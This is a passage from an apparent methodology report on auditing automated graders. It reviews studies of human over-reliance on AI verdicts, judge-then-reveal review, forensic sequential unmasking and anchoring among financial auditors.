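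The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited through Prolific were right on 75.1% individually, or 80.6% when several voted. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the voters 71.3%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's label for the rest was right on 89.3%, better than either alone. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the 89.3% may be slightly too high.

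The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people rate the sentences it was unsure about. There were ten groups, averaging about 72 people each. One group worked unaided. Two saw only material that the AI had gathered, either its search results alone or the results with selected quotations. Six saw various combinations of its reasoning, labels and confidence. The last group saw a "debate" made up of one output with arguments that the sentence was accurate and another with arguments that it wasn't.

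The table gives results for the 280 low-confidence sentences. The last column and the 45% figure are derived from the study's reported accuracy rates and do not appear in the study itself.

| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Share of the AI's labels they contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | about 42% |
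| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | about 38% |
| Quotations, reasoning and labels | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | about 26% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and labels were slightly more accurate overall than people who saw neither, though the difference could be chance. The difference was small because two large effects partly offset each other. The AI's help removed about half of people's mistakes on sentences it had judged correctly, but it also removed about a quarter of their correct answers on sentences it had judged wrongly. People were therefore deferring selectively. The AI was right in only about 42% of its disagreements with people on these sentences, so deferring indiscriminately would have made them less accurate.

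For an audit, the last column matters more. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of these sentences. Unaided raters contradicted it on about 42%, so their raw disagreement rate was close to its actual error rate. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and labels contradicted it on about 26%. Their labels were slightly better than the unaided group's, but their disagreement rate was a much worse estimate of the AI's error rate.

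Showing only the search results and quotations avoided this problem. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. But the evidence that it improves accuracy is weaker than the study's conclusions suggest. The improvement over the unaided group had a p-value of 0.023, and the study compared nine kinds of help with that group. Even if none of them had any effect, there would be a fair chance that one would look this good. The evidence that showing reasoning together with labels does harm is stronger, with p-values below 0.001.

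The search results alone made no clear difference. Debate didn't mislead people, but it didn't help them either. The debate screen had twice as much text as the next longest, and Jain and colleagues suspect people may have ignored it.

Displaying the AI's confidence was also disappointing. Dratsch had suggested it as a safeguard, reasonably expecting people to be warier when confidence was low. In the DeepMind experiment, people who saw the label and the confidence figure still did worse than unaided raters on sentences where the AI was wrong. They had a clear warning, since the figure was never above 62% on these sentences and the lowest possible was 50%. People who saw the label alone did not do significantly worse than the unaided group, but this does not show that the label alone is safe. The p-values for the two conditions fell on either side of 0.05, and the study does not report a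 direct test between them.

### Practice, money and time

The researchers later opened the version with search results and quotations to all participants. Individuals were 75.1% accurate on the low-confidence sentences, and a majority vote was 84.5% accurate. Combining these votes with the AI's confident labels brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, the study's best result.

Practice may explain much of that. In a third round, when the raters had more experience of fact-checking, those working unaided got 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences right, up from 67.3% in the second round. The quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including the labels and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Auditors who work on the same grader for months will probably resemble these practised raters more than the newcomers, so a screen that helps them in their first week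 could make them less accurate later.

Paying for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the reasoning and labels still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. This bonus was much more generous than the one in the emissions experiment, so it is harder to blame deference on laziness alone.

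Every form of AI help also made people take longer on each sentence, and the bare search results slowed them down most. A grader's verdict on a short program might still speed up an audit, especially if it points to a line that the auditor can check at a glance. But a team that wants to show verdicts for speed should first time its auditors with and without them.

The study implies that hiding the label matters more when teams send people only the grader's uncertain verdicts than when they send a random sample. Sending only uncertain verdicts uses auditors' time efficiently, but it selects the cases where they should defer to the grader least. It also provides little information about the grader's confident errors, which the auditors never see.

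Showing the evidence without the verdict has its own limits. If every quotation contradicts a sentence, the auditor can guess the verdict. And a grader that overlooked a requirement will not gather evidence about it. For a coding solution, the output of the grader's tests is useful, but the auditor also needs the full list of requirements and a way to run other tests. Otherwise the auditor may miss the same requirement as the grader, even with the verdict hidden.

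### Showing several answers, or dividing the task

Another way to reduce the influence of a single verdict is to show it beside alternatives. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) did this only for the questions where GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, was least confident. They showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

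Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. On the rest, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance. That may be too harsh, since people did no worse on the questions the model got wrong. But the researchers also noticed that participants fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right.

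Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing three answers in random order and leaving out the model's confidence, but it didn't work. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people answered 36.7% correctly without help and 20.6% correctly with the three answers. They did better with the three answers on questions that Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues caution that differences between the conditions do not establish cause, and on some questions the benchmark model could search the web while the assistant could not.

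In some cases, the answer the model ranked first was wrong but another answer on the screen was right. When people chose from the list in these cases, they picked the right answer 11% of the time in one set of questions about deception and 16% of the time in one about values, which is worse than picking at random among three. They could not see which answer the model ranked first, so they were not deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer was probably more persuasive, and hiding the score would not protect an auditor from a persuasive explanation.

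Unaided people recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for AI agents. With the three answers, they recognised only 81.2%, although they became better at recognising safe plans. For a team mainly concerned with false passes, this is a bad trade-off even if the total number of mistakes stays the same.

Both groups of researchers also tried dividing each question into smaller ones, with the model answering the parts where its confidence was high and people answering the rest. In Xu and colleagues' version, this helped with questions about long texts but not with spotting deception. GPT-5-mini divided conversations by surface topic, such as gardening advice, and wrote no question about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. In Shi and colleagues' version, the model filled in 96% of the smaller answers on a set of questions about culture, so people were again mostly checking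 its work.

### Naming the facts first

Dietz's proposal also divides the work, with experts listing the information that matters and the model only looking for it. People decide which questions to ask, a decision the model got wrong in the gardening example.

The expert first reads several systems' answers in random order, with the systems' names removed, and highlights passages or writes notes. In Dietz's example, which is about rising demand for avocados, the expert highlights a passage about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and notes that crime has increased. The model turns this into a question that it can check against any answer, and the expert may edit the question. The expert also marks the item as something an answer must contain, should contain or should avoid.

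Next, the expert can test the item's wording, which may be too narrow to match any answer or too broad to separate good answers from mediocre ones. The software shows which answers match the item, with a quotation and a grade up to 5 for how fully each answer covers it. Once the list is finished, the model checks every answer against every item, and the software combines the grades into a score.

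This sequence prevents one kind of anchoring, because the expert writes down what matters before the model makes any judgment. It also makes the model's task easier to check. People did well at comparing two numbers in an emissions table and badly at applying a complicated definition, and deciding whether a text mentions crime in the avocado trade is more like the first task.

The expert can still overlook something important. Reading real answers makes relevant facts easier to recognise, but the expert may never list a fact that all the systems omitted. Similarly, a coding solution could satisfy every listed requirement but fail one that nobody listed.

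Some of the tool's features could also let the model's behaviour influence the standard. An expert who rewrites an item until the model finds the expected passages is tuning the grader, so those answers are no longer a fair test of it. The last screen shows how the systems rank and lets the expert change the weight of each category. Dietz intends this as a check that the ranking agrees with the expert's informed judgment. But an expert could instead adjust the weights until a favourite wins, although hiding the systems' names would make that harder.

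The model can also misread an answer, so people still have to audit its grades. Auditors can see the model's grade and quotation from the start, or look for the fact themselves first. Seeing the quotation makes a false match easy to reject, but when the model misses a match there is no quotation to show, and the auditor has to search the whole answer for the fact.

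## Judging first and seeing the verdict afterwards

In judge-then-reveal review, the auditor searches an answer for a fact before looking at the model's grade. Teams choose this order because they want the auditor's judgment to be independent of the model's, but also want the auditor to benefit from anything the model found.

### Two records from one auditor

The auditor starts with the task, the work and the criteria, as in blind review, and records a judgment with reasons. For a coding solution, the reasons might name the requirement that the program breaks and an input that shows it. The software then locks this record and shows the automated verdict and any explanation for it. The auditor may then change the judgment but must give a reason. The software stores both versions.

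The first judgment is for measurement. Because the auditor made it before seeing the verdict, the team can treat it like any other blind judgment and apply the same corrections for missed errors and false alarms. The team can use the final judgment to correct the grader's mistakes. It is based on more information and may be a better label, but the auditor has seen the verdict by then, so agreement with the grader is not independent evidence that the grader is accurate.

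In the running example, the first judgments on the 1,000 passes contain 95 objections, of which 48 are sound. Suppose that auditors withdraw 20% of the sound objections and 80% of the mistaken ones after seeing the verdict. About 48 objections remain, and 38 of them are sound. The team can estimate the grader's error rate from the original 95 and send the remaining 48 to an adjudicator. If the auditors had seen the verdict from the start, the team might have ended up with the same remaining 48 and no record of the other 47.

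An adjudicator should also review some of the 47 withdrawn objections, since about ten of them were right. The auditors' stated reasons for withdrawing can help the adjudicator decide which to review first. An auditor who writes "I ran that input again and the program handled it" has probably corrected a mistake, while one who writes "the grader is probably right" may have withdrawn a correct objection.

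Seeing the verdict afterwards is likely to help most when the grader names a fault in a solution that the auditor passed. If the auditor has found a fault and the grader passes the solution without giving reasons, the auditor has nothing new to check.

The team also has to decide whether to reveal each verdict immediately or wait until the auditor has judged the whole batch. Revealing it immediately is convenient because the work is still fresh in the auditor's mind, but it also lets the auditor notice patterns in the grader's verdicts. An auditor who has learned that the grader always penalises missing comments, for example, may start predicting its verdicts, and their initial judgments of later items would then no longer be fully blind. Waiting prevents this, but the auditor has to reread the work.

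### An experiment with veterinary radiologists

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw an AI system's output together with the X-rays. The other eight made provisional decisions before clicking a button to reveal the output, and could then revise their answers.

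The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding and flagged the finding with a red triangle when the figure was 60% or higher. The researchers judged accuracy against older labels from 10 to 13 radiologists per image, counting a finding as present if at least half of them had identified it.

| | AI output first (11 radiologists) | AI output second (8 radiologists) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
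| Unflagged findings marked as present | 7% | 8% |
| Jump in acceptance at the flag threshold | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which they called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only for the types of finding on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

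The jump at the threshold is the clearest evidence that the flags influenced people. A finding with 61% confidence is hardly more likely to be real than one with 59%, but only the first has a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the output first accepted 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. The other group accepted 25% and 40%.

Radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions after seeing the AI's. That rate understates how willing they were to change their minds, because they already agreed with the AI on most findings, usually that nothing was there. But even when they disagreed with it, they changed only about 5% of their decisions.

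The revisions also give a rough idea of what these radiologists would have done without AI. In 47 cases, they accepted a flagged finding they had first left out. The AI flagged about 11% of all findings, or roughly 1,160 across the eight radiologists, so the revisions raised acceptance of flagged findings by about four percentage points, from an inferred 61% before the reveal to 65% after it. The group that saw the AI's output first accepted 71%. A low revision rate in judge-then-reveal review therefore doesn't mean that the same people would resist a verdict they saw from the start.

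The AI was right on 94% of findings, and the radiologists who judged first were right on 90%. Their final answers differed from the AI's on about 11% of findings. These figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements. By the break-even rule for deference, the radiologists would have been more accurate if they had accepted the AI's answer more often.

The groups differed little in accuracy. Radiologists who saw the output first did slightly better when the AI was right and slightly worse when it was wrong, as we would expect if they followed it more in both cases. But the four-point difference when the AI was wrong is well within sampling error. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, since only 7% of the findings were present and marking everything as absent would have scored 93%.

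Judging first did not take detectably longer. The average time per image was 189 seconds in one group and 191 in the other. With so few radiologists, though, the study could easily have missed a difference of a minute.

The small sample limits the other results too. Before analysing the data, Fogliato and colleagues calculated that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point in agreement with the AI. They also used a lenient significance level, 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05, and the difference between 71% and 65% had a one-sided p-value of 0.07. The evidence for the jump at the threshold is stronger, with a p-value below 0.01. Most of the extra acceptance came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health, but the researchers looked for that pattern only after seeing their results. The radiologists had one image per animal and no clinical notes,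 and knew that their answers would not affect any treatment.

When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 11% of cases if they had seen the AI's output first and in 6% if they had judged first. This difference is uncertain too, but it suggests that people who have already committed to a judgment may be less likely to doubt it when the AI disagrees. Audit software should therefore send disagreements to an adjudicator without waiting for the auditor to ask.

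### Wrong advice before and after a judgment

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that wrong advice can do harm even when people see it after making their own judgement. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

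Every participant completed two steps for each case. In one step, they rated the probability of guilt themselves as high, medium or low. In the other, they saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or modified it. Half did the AI step first.

| | AI step first (76 people) | Own judgment first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct when the AI was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Own judgments correct in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |
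| Correct when confirming or modifying the wrong assessment | 34.2% | 43.2% |

The first row shows why measurement needs a judgment made before people see the AI's assessment. People who had already seen the wrong assessment were much less accurate, even though it was no longer on the screen. The second row shows that seeing the assessment made people more accurate when the AI was right.

The third row shows that people who judge first can still abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's assessment. In that group, 49 people were right about the third case beforehand, but only 32 were right afterwards. By then, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be chance. Of those in the judge-first group who ended up wrong, only ten gave the AI's answer. The other 32 chose "medium", which the researchers counted as wrong. An auditor could similarly change a correct fail to "unclear"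 without endorsing the grader's pass.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The evidence was clearer than in the first experiment, and the AI was wrong in three cases. Seeing the AI's wrong assessment first moved people's judgments nine or ten points towards the wrong answer. When the evidence pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the average rating was 18 among those who judged first and 28 among those who had already seen the AI's assessment. When the evidence pointed to guilt but the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. The benefit of seeing a correct assessment first was large in the first experiment but no longer statistically significant in the second.

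When people confirmed or modified the AI's assessments, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of those who saw its assessments from the start. Agudo and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's assessments again removed the advantage of judging first. The first experiment supports this better, because the second used a 100-point scale for people's own judgments and a three-level scale when they confirmed or modified the AI's, so we can't directly count how many people abandoned a correct answer.

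The radiologists kept nearly all of their first judgments, whereas about a third of the correct judgments in the first criminal-case experiment disappeared. Expertise may explain part of the difference, and so may the design of the second screen. The radiologists' answers stayed in place unless they changed them, while Agudo and colleagues' participants had to confirm or modify the AI's answer, which made that answer the default. An audit screen should show the auditor's own judgment as the default and ask whether the explanation gives a reason to change it.

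### Other comparisons of the two orders

Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), who asked people to estimate the probability that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People were more accurate when they made an estimate, saw an algorithm's prediction and then estimated again than when they saw the prediction first or not at all. Fogliato and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal. In a similar experiment in 2021, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance between the two orders.

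*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) gives only indirect support for judging first, though people often cite it as evidence. In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers tested three ways of making people think before they followed the AI, which were deciding first, waiting 30 seconds for the suggestion, or having to click a button to see it. They then combined the results.

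| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Three designs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall accuracy. The reduction was not statistically significant on a stricter measure that also required the best replacement. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

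People who saw wrong suggestions under these designs were still much less accurate than people who had no AI. If those who decided first were typical of the three groups, many of them must have started with the right ingredient and abandoned it, which would match the first criminal-case experiment. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people liked and trusted the system less in the conditions where they followed its wrong suggestions less often, so auditors' complaints about an extra step are a poor reason to remove it.

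### Whether a first judgment becomes an anchor

Recording a judgment first may keep an auditor from anchoring on the grader's verdict, but the auditor may then anchor on their own score. Suppose an auditor gives an essay 4 out of 10 and writes a paragraph defending the score, then sees the grader's well-founded 8 and moves only to 5. The audit has an independent first score, but the auditor has learned little from a correct verdict. The selective accessibility theory would predict a similar result, because defending the 4 brings reasons for it to mind, but the evidence is now against that theory.

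The radiologists' reluctance to revise fits this objection, but anchoring isn't the only explanation. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. Their data also show that radiologists often spent little time on the AI's output after revealing it. A second screen that showed only the disagreements might help if the problem was inattention, but probably not if people were attached to their answers.

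Psychologists have studied provisional judgments in criminal cases, with conflicting results. *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* reports that asking for such judgments can make people slower to change their minds. *The dynamical quantum Zeno effect in quantum decision theory* (2020) describes an experiment in which people read about a murder suspect and then received evidence of his guilt. Those who had to state and justify an opinion along the way were slower to switch from believing him innocent to believing him guilty. Judge-then-reveal review may have the same effect on auditors, since it also asks people to justify their first judgment.

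Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, found the reverse. They gave summaries of six real Polish cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence lawyers and 40 people without legal training. One half of each summary suggested guilt and the other half innocence. Participants rated guilt from 1 to 10 after each case, and in three cases also halfway through.

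| Order of the evidence | Final rating, no earlier rating | Final rating after a rating halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt, then innocence | 4.54 | 4.00 |
| Innocence, then guilt | 5.38 | 5.77 |

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, a later paper by Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), reports these averages. People who had committed themselves to a first rating moved about half a point further towards the later evidence, whereas anchoring on that rating would have kept their final one closer to the early evidence. The researchers did not detect a difference in this between legal professionals and laypeople. They could not check that participants followed the instructions, because people filled in the booklets at home and might have read a whole case before giving the first rating.

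Qiao and Lagnado report a compatible result from 159 people. The order of the evidence made no detectable difference when people gave one judgment at the end, but later evidence had more influence when they judged step by step.

*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) found that stating an early leaning did not detectably change mock jurors' verdicts or estimates of guilt. In two studies with 221 and 332 participants, jurors considered whether an employee had stolen money from a company safe, and some had to say after half of the evidence which verdict they were leaning towards. In the second study, when the incriminating evidence came first, the average effect on the estimated probability of guilt was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a small effect remains possible.

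In the second study, the group that leaned less towards conviction halfway through gave higher final estimates of guilt. Among people who had seen only evidence of innocence by then, about 12% leaned towards conviction, but the group's final estimates of the probability of guilt averaged 64%. Among those who had seen only evidence of guilt, 60% leaned towards conviction, and the group's final estimates averaged 53%. Engel and colleagues interpret this as people correcting for a one-sided start, but the weight people gave to the most recent evidence would produce much the same pattern.

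These studies provide little support for the idea that people usually stick to a judgment once they have stated it. But auditors may change their judgments less readily than these studies suggest, because the jurors received new facts after their provisional judgments. An automated verdict is often just another opinion about work the auditor has already examined, and an opinion is easier to dismiss than a fact. This is a reason to show auditors the grader's evidence and explanation too, at least when they disagree with the verdict.

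An auditor who refuses to change their mind after seeing the automated verdict doesn't harm measurement, because they make their first judgment before seeing it. For correction, an adjudicator can settle any remaining disagreements, so the team doesn't have to rely on the auditor to reconsider. Agudo and colleagues also recommend that a separate person or committee examine the differences between human and AI judgments.

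Language models may not respond to the two steps as people do. Bessis and colleagues tried the same Polish cases on two older OpenAI models. Giving a rating halfway raised GPT-4o's final ratings of guilt in both orders, from 3.54 to 4.24 when the evidence of innocence came last and from 4.77 to 6.04 when the evidence of guilt came last. The effects on GPT-5.2 were much smaller. A team that uses a model as a second grader can avoid the problem by asking for each judgment in a fresh session.

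### Earlier uses in AI evaluation

The makers of GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, had expert reviewers check the answer key. The reviewers answered each question, then saw the key and the question writer's explanation, and then gave feedback. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the experts' accuracy as 65%, or 74% after allowing for problems they identified in retrospect.

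The 65% comes from the answers that experts gave before they saw the key. The 74% also allows for slips, which people can rarely recognize until they see the right answer. This allowance can only raise the score, because experts could explain their wrong answers but kept the credit for lucky guesses among the four options. The 65% is therefore the safer measure of how well experts did unaided, and the reviewers' later comments are more useful for repairing questions.

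The first answers also helped to select GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers had answered correctly and most skilled non-experts had answered wrongly. The answers were useful for this only because people gave them before seeing the key.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 agreed with people on MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots. When someone's choice between two answers differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

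This shows that many of the disagreements were not clear errors by GPT-4, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was right in the 34%. The researchers revealed GPT-4's judgment only when it differed from the human's, so any change of mind could only increase agreement. In the earlier example with 1,300 solutions, blind auditors agree with the grader on 88.1%. If they changed their minds in 34% of the disagreements, agreement would rise to 92.1% with no improvement in the grader.

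A useful comparison would be to show people who agreed with GPT-4 an equally fluent argument for the other answer. If a third of them also changed their minds, the 34% would be stronger evidence that fluent arguments are persuasive than that GPT-4 is accurate.

### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have a stricter version of judge-then-reveal review, called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner studies crime-scene evidence, such as a fingerprint, and records its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the examiner can make only limited changes afterwards and has to document them.

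Judging first is meant to prevent circular reasoning. An examiner who knows the suspect's print may start to see its features in a blurred print from the scene. *Biased and Biasing* connects the FBI laboratory's greater use of this linear approach to its mistaken fingerprint identification of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official investigation had found that circular reasoning contributed to the error.

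A machine's score can distort a comparison in a similar way. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which people compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. Each match had a similarity score that was actually random. People thought that faces with higher scores looked more like the criminal, and the scores also seem to have affected which face they chose. Although all three matches were presumably innocent, 74% of people identified one of them as the culprit. Likewise, an auditor who knows that a program failed for mishandling dates may see a fault in date-handling code that is merely unusual.

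The forensic procedure suggests two improvements to an ordinary judge-then-reveal audit. Auditors could record their observations, such as the inputs they tried and the program's output for each, along with their conclusions. A list of test results is harder to reinterpret after the reveal than a bare "pass". The team could also accept a revision only if the auditor cites something in the work or the criteria as the reason for it. This would let auditors correct a mistake, such as a missed fault, but not change their verdict merely because the grader's confidence impressed them.

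A later version of the procedure applies the same idea to everything an examiner sees. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, examiners should start with the evidence and then receive other relevant information in an order that depends on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. In an audit, the auditor might see the work and criteria first, then test results, then the grader's quotations, and finally its explanation and verdict. If the auditor recorded a judgment at each stage, the team could tell which piece of information had changed it.

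But each stage takes time, and in Qiao and Lagnado's study, making judgments step by step gave later evidence more influence. The auditor sees the verdict last in this sequence, so it may have more influence too. For routine items, two recorded judgments are probably enough, one before the auditor sees anything from the grader and one at the end. The extra stages can be saved for cases where the team needs to know why the auditor's judgment changed.

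## Financial auditors who already know the client's figure

Financial auditors use a routine check, called an analytical procedure, that should follow the same order as judge-then-reveal review. They predict a figure in the client's accounts, compare the prediction with the figure the client reported, and investigate if the gap is too large. For example, they can predict a bank's interest income by multiplying its average loans by its average interest rate. In practice, auditors often know the client's figure before they make the prediction.

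### A prediction made with the answer in view

The comparison is informative only if the prediction is independent of the client's figure. The financial auditor has to judge things like how fast sales probably grew, and one who has seen the client's total may settle on a growth rate that leads to it. Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, call this circular reasoning, because the client's figure influences the prediction meant to test it. Suppose an independent prediction would be $2 million below the client's figure. If the financial auditor's prediction moves halfway towards that figure, the gap shrinks to $1 million and may no longer seem worth investigating.

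Research on this goes back to an experiment Kinney and Uecker published in 1982. Audit seniors, the experienced staff who do much of the daily work on an audit, anchored on the client's figure when they decided which values would need investigation. Kinney and Uecker suggested that auditors form a prediction without considering that figure. According to Bell and Wright's *When Judgment Counts* (1997), findings like these are why the US standard on analytical procedures specifies that the prediction be "developed by the auditor".

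Biggs and Wild (1985), in *An Investigation of Auditor Judgment in Analytical Review*, also found that financial auditors' predictions leaned towards the client's unaudited figures, but less so when they had more audited information. Pike and colleagues report that in several of the early studies, people with biased predictions asked for additional information about as often as people with unbiased ones, so a supervisor could not have spotted the bias by counting requests.

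### From prediction to conclusion

The early studies examined only auditors' predictions, so Pike and colleagues tested how the bias affected the rest of the procedure. Their participants were 59 senior auditors, with about four years' experience on average, who were attending a training session at one of the four largest accounting firms. All of them received three years of a manufacturer's audited accounts and predicted its gross profit (sales minus the cost of the goods sold) for the current year. A randomly chosen 31 also received the current year's unaudited accounts, while the other 28 predicted without them.

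The client had reported a gross profit of $20.0 million, which was $1 million too high. It recorded its costs at planned amounts during the year, and management had not properly adjusted them to actual spending.

After making their predictions, all the seniors saw the client's figure, and a manager instructed them in a note to investigate the increase in gross profit. They received five possible causes, of which two were innocent (cheaper raw materials and a shift towards more profitable products) and three were accounting errors. The seniors rated how likely each cause was, read the result of one check on each, ranked the checks by relevance and chose the best explanation. Both groups therefore knew the client's figure before they investigated, and differed only in when they learned it.

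| Stage | Predicted with the client's figure in view (31) | Predicted without it (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | $19.7 million | $18.1 million |
| First rating of the client's figure (1 = misstated, 10 = reasonable) | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Average likelihood of the innocent causes (1–10) | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Average likelihood of the accounting errors (1–10) | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Ranked the check on the correct cause as most relevant | 6 (19%) | 16 (57%) |
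| Chose the correct cause | 4 (12.9%) | 15 (53.6%) |
| Final rating of the client's figure (1–10) | 6.2 | 5.1 |

Seeing the client's figure moved the average prediction about 85% of the way from $18.1 million to $20.0 million. In a real audit, some of these seniors might have stopped there, because their predictions were on average only $0.8 million from the client's figure. The manager's note gave them a second chance to find the error.

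The correct gross profit was about $19.0 million. The average prediction was about $0.7 million too high in the first group and $0.9 million too low in the second, so the independent predictions were no closer to the truth. They were more useful because they did not depend on the figure under test and differed from it enough to require an explanation. Likewise, a blind auditor can be less accurate than the model grader and still provide better evidence of the grader's errors than an auditor who saw its verdict.

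Seniors who had seen the figure when they made their predictions thought innocent causes clearly more likely than errors, while the others did not clearly favour either kind. The groups also then differed over which evidence mattered. Among seniors who ranked the right check highest, only 2 of the 6 in the first group chose the correct cause, compared with 14 of the 16 in the second. These numbers are small, but they suggest that directing people to the right evidence may not be enough once they have a biased prediction.

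The 41-point difference in the final choice is large. With so few participants, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 19 to 63 points, but even the lower end would matter in an audit. The first group was right less often than the 20% expected from picking one of the five causes at random.

The final ratings are weaker evidence. The groups differed by one point, with a one-sided p-value of 0.05, which was less than half the gap in their first ratings. Most of that change came from seniors who had predicted independently and became more favourable to the client's figure as they investigated. Pike and colleagues calculate that how the seniors weighed the correct cause and its evidence explains the effect of timing on the final ratings. This is plausible, but they measured the weighing and did not control it, so the calculation can't establish that it caused the effect. They also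 take their results as support for selective accessibility, the theory of anchoring that later experiments have contradicted, though the results don't depend on the theory being right.

A larger gap is that the client's figure was wrong for every participant, so the experiment measured something like a catch rate but no false alarm rate. About 85% of the second group blamed some kind of accounting error, compared with 35% of the first. If the client's figure had been correct, the second group's readiness to suspect an error might have produced more false alarms.

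### Explanations that favour the client

A financial auditor who finds a gap between the client's figure and the predicted one can still accept the wrong explanation for it. Kinney and Haynes (1990), in *Analytical Procedure Results as Substantive Evidence*, give an example in which a company spends $10 more than expected on labour and $10 less on materials, while a stock-counting error takes another $10 off its recorded costs. The recorded total is $10 below the prediction. An auditor looking for the reason is likely to find the lower materials costs, which account for exactly $10, and stop. The auditor has no obvious reason to look for the higher labour costs, which would show that $10 was still unexplained.

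The paper's invented example shows how much this could matter. The client's figure is seriously wrong in 40 of 100 audits. Auditors wrongly accept 5 of these figures at the first comparison and another 15 after investigating the remaining gaps, so half of the bad figures get through, most of them after the procedure had raised a warning.

Something similar could happen when an adjudicator settles a disagreement between a blind auditor and a model grader. If the adjudicator starts by asking how the grader might have been right, they may accept a partial explanation and close the case. Kinney and Haynes cite an experiment by Koonce that suggests a remedy. Financial auditors who had written an innocent explanation for an unusual result still thought it the most likely one, unless the researcher explicitly asked them to write a counter-explanation. Bell and Wright recommend that financial auditors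 list possible causes themselves before they ask management, because a plausible answer from the client can keep them from thinking of others. An auditor could do the same before reading a grader's explanation.

### The curse of knowledge

Clients give financial auditors conclusions as well as figures. In *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008) describe management as the "first mover" and the financial auditor as the second, who has to reach an independent view of something management has already judged. Second movers are prone to the curse of knowledge, the inability to ignore information they have already processed. For instance, someone who has heard the answer to a riddle finds it hard to judge how difficult the riddle is.

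Earley and colleagues ran an experiment on this using weaknesses in a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in its accounts. Letting one employee both approve and make payments is one such weakness. Management classifies each weakness by severity, and the financial auditor then assesses it separately. Knowing management's classification influenced the auditors' initial assessments.

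The experiment also tested whether financial auditors use management's classification on purpose, because they think it is informative, or are influenced by it without intending to be. The results pointed to an unintended effect. A warning not to trust management can change a deliberate decision but may do little about an influence that people don't notice. Pike and colleagues report that instructions, accountability and experience had all failed to remove this kind of bias in earlier studies.

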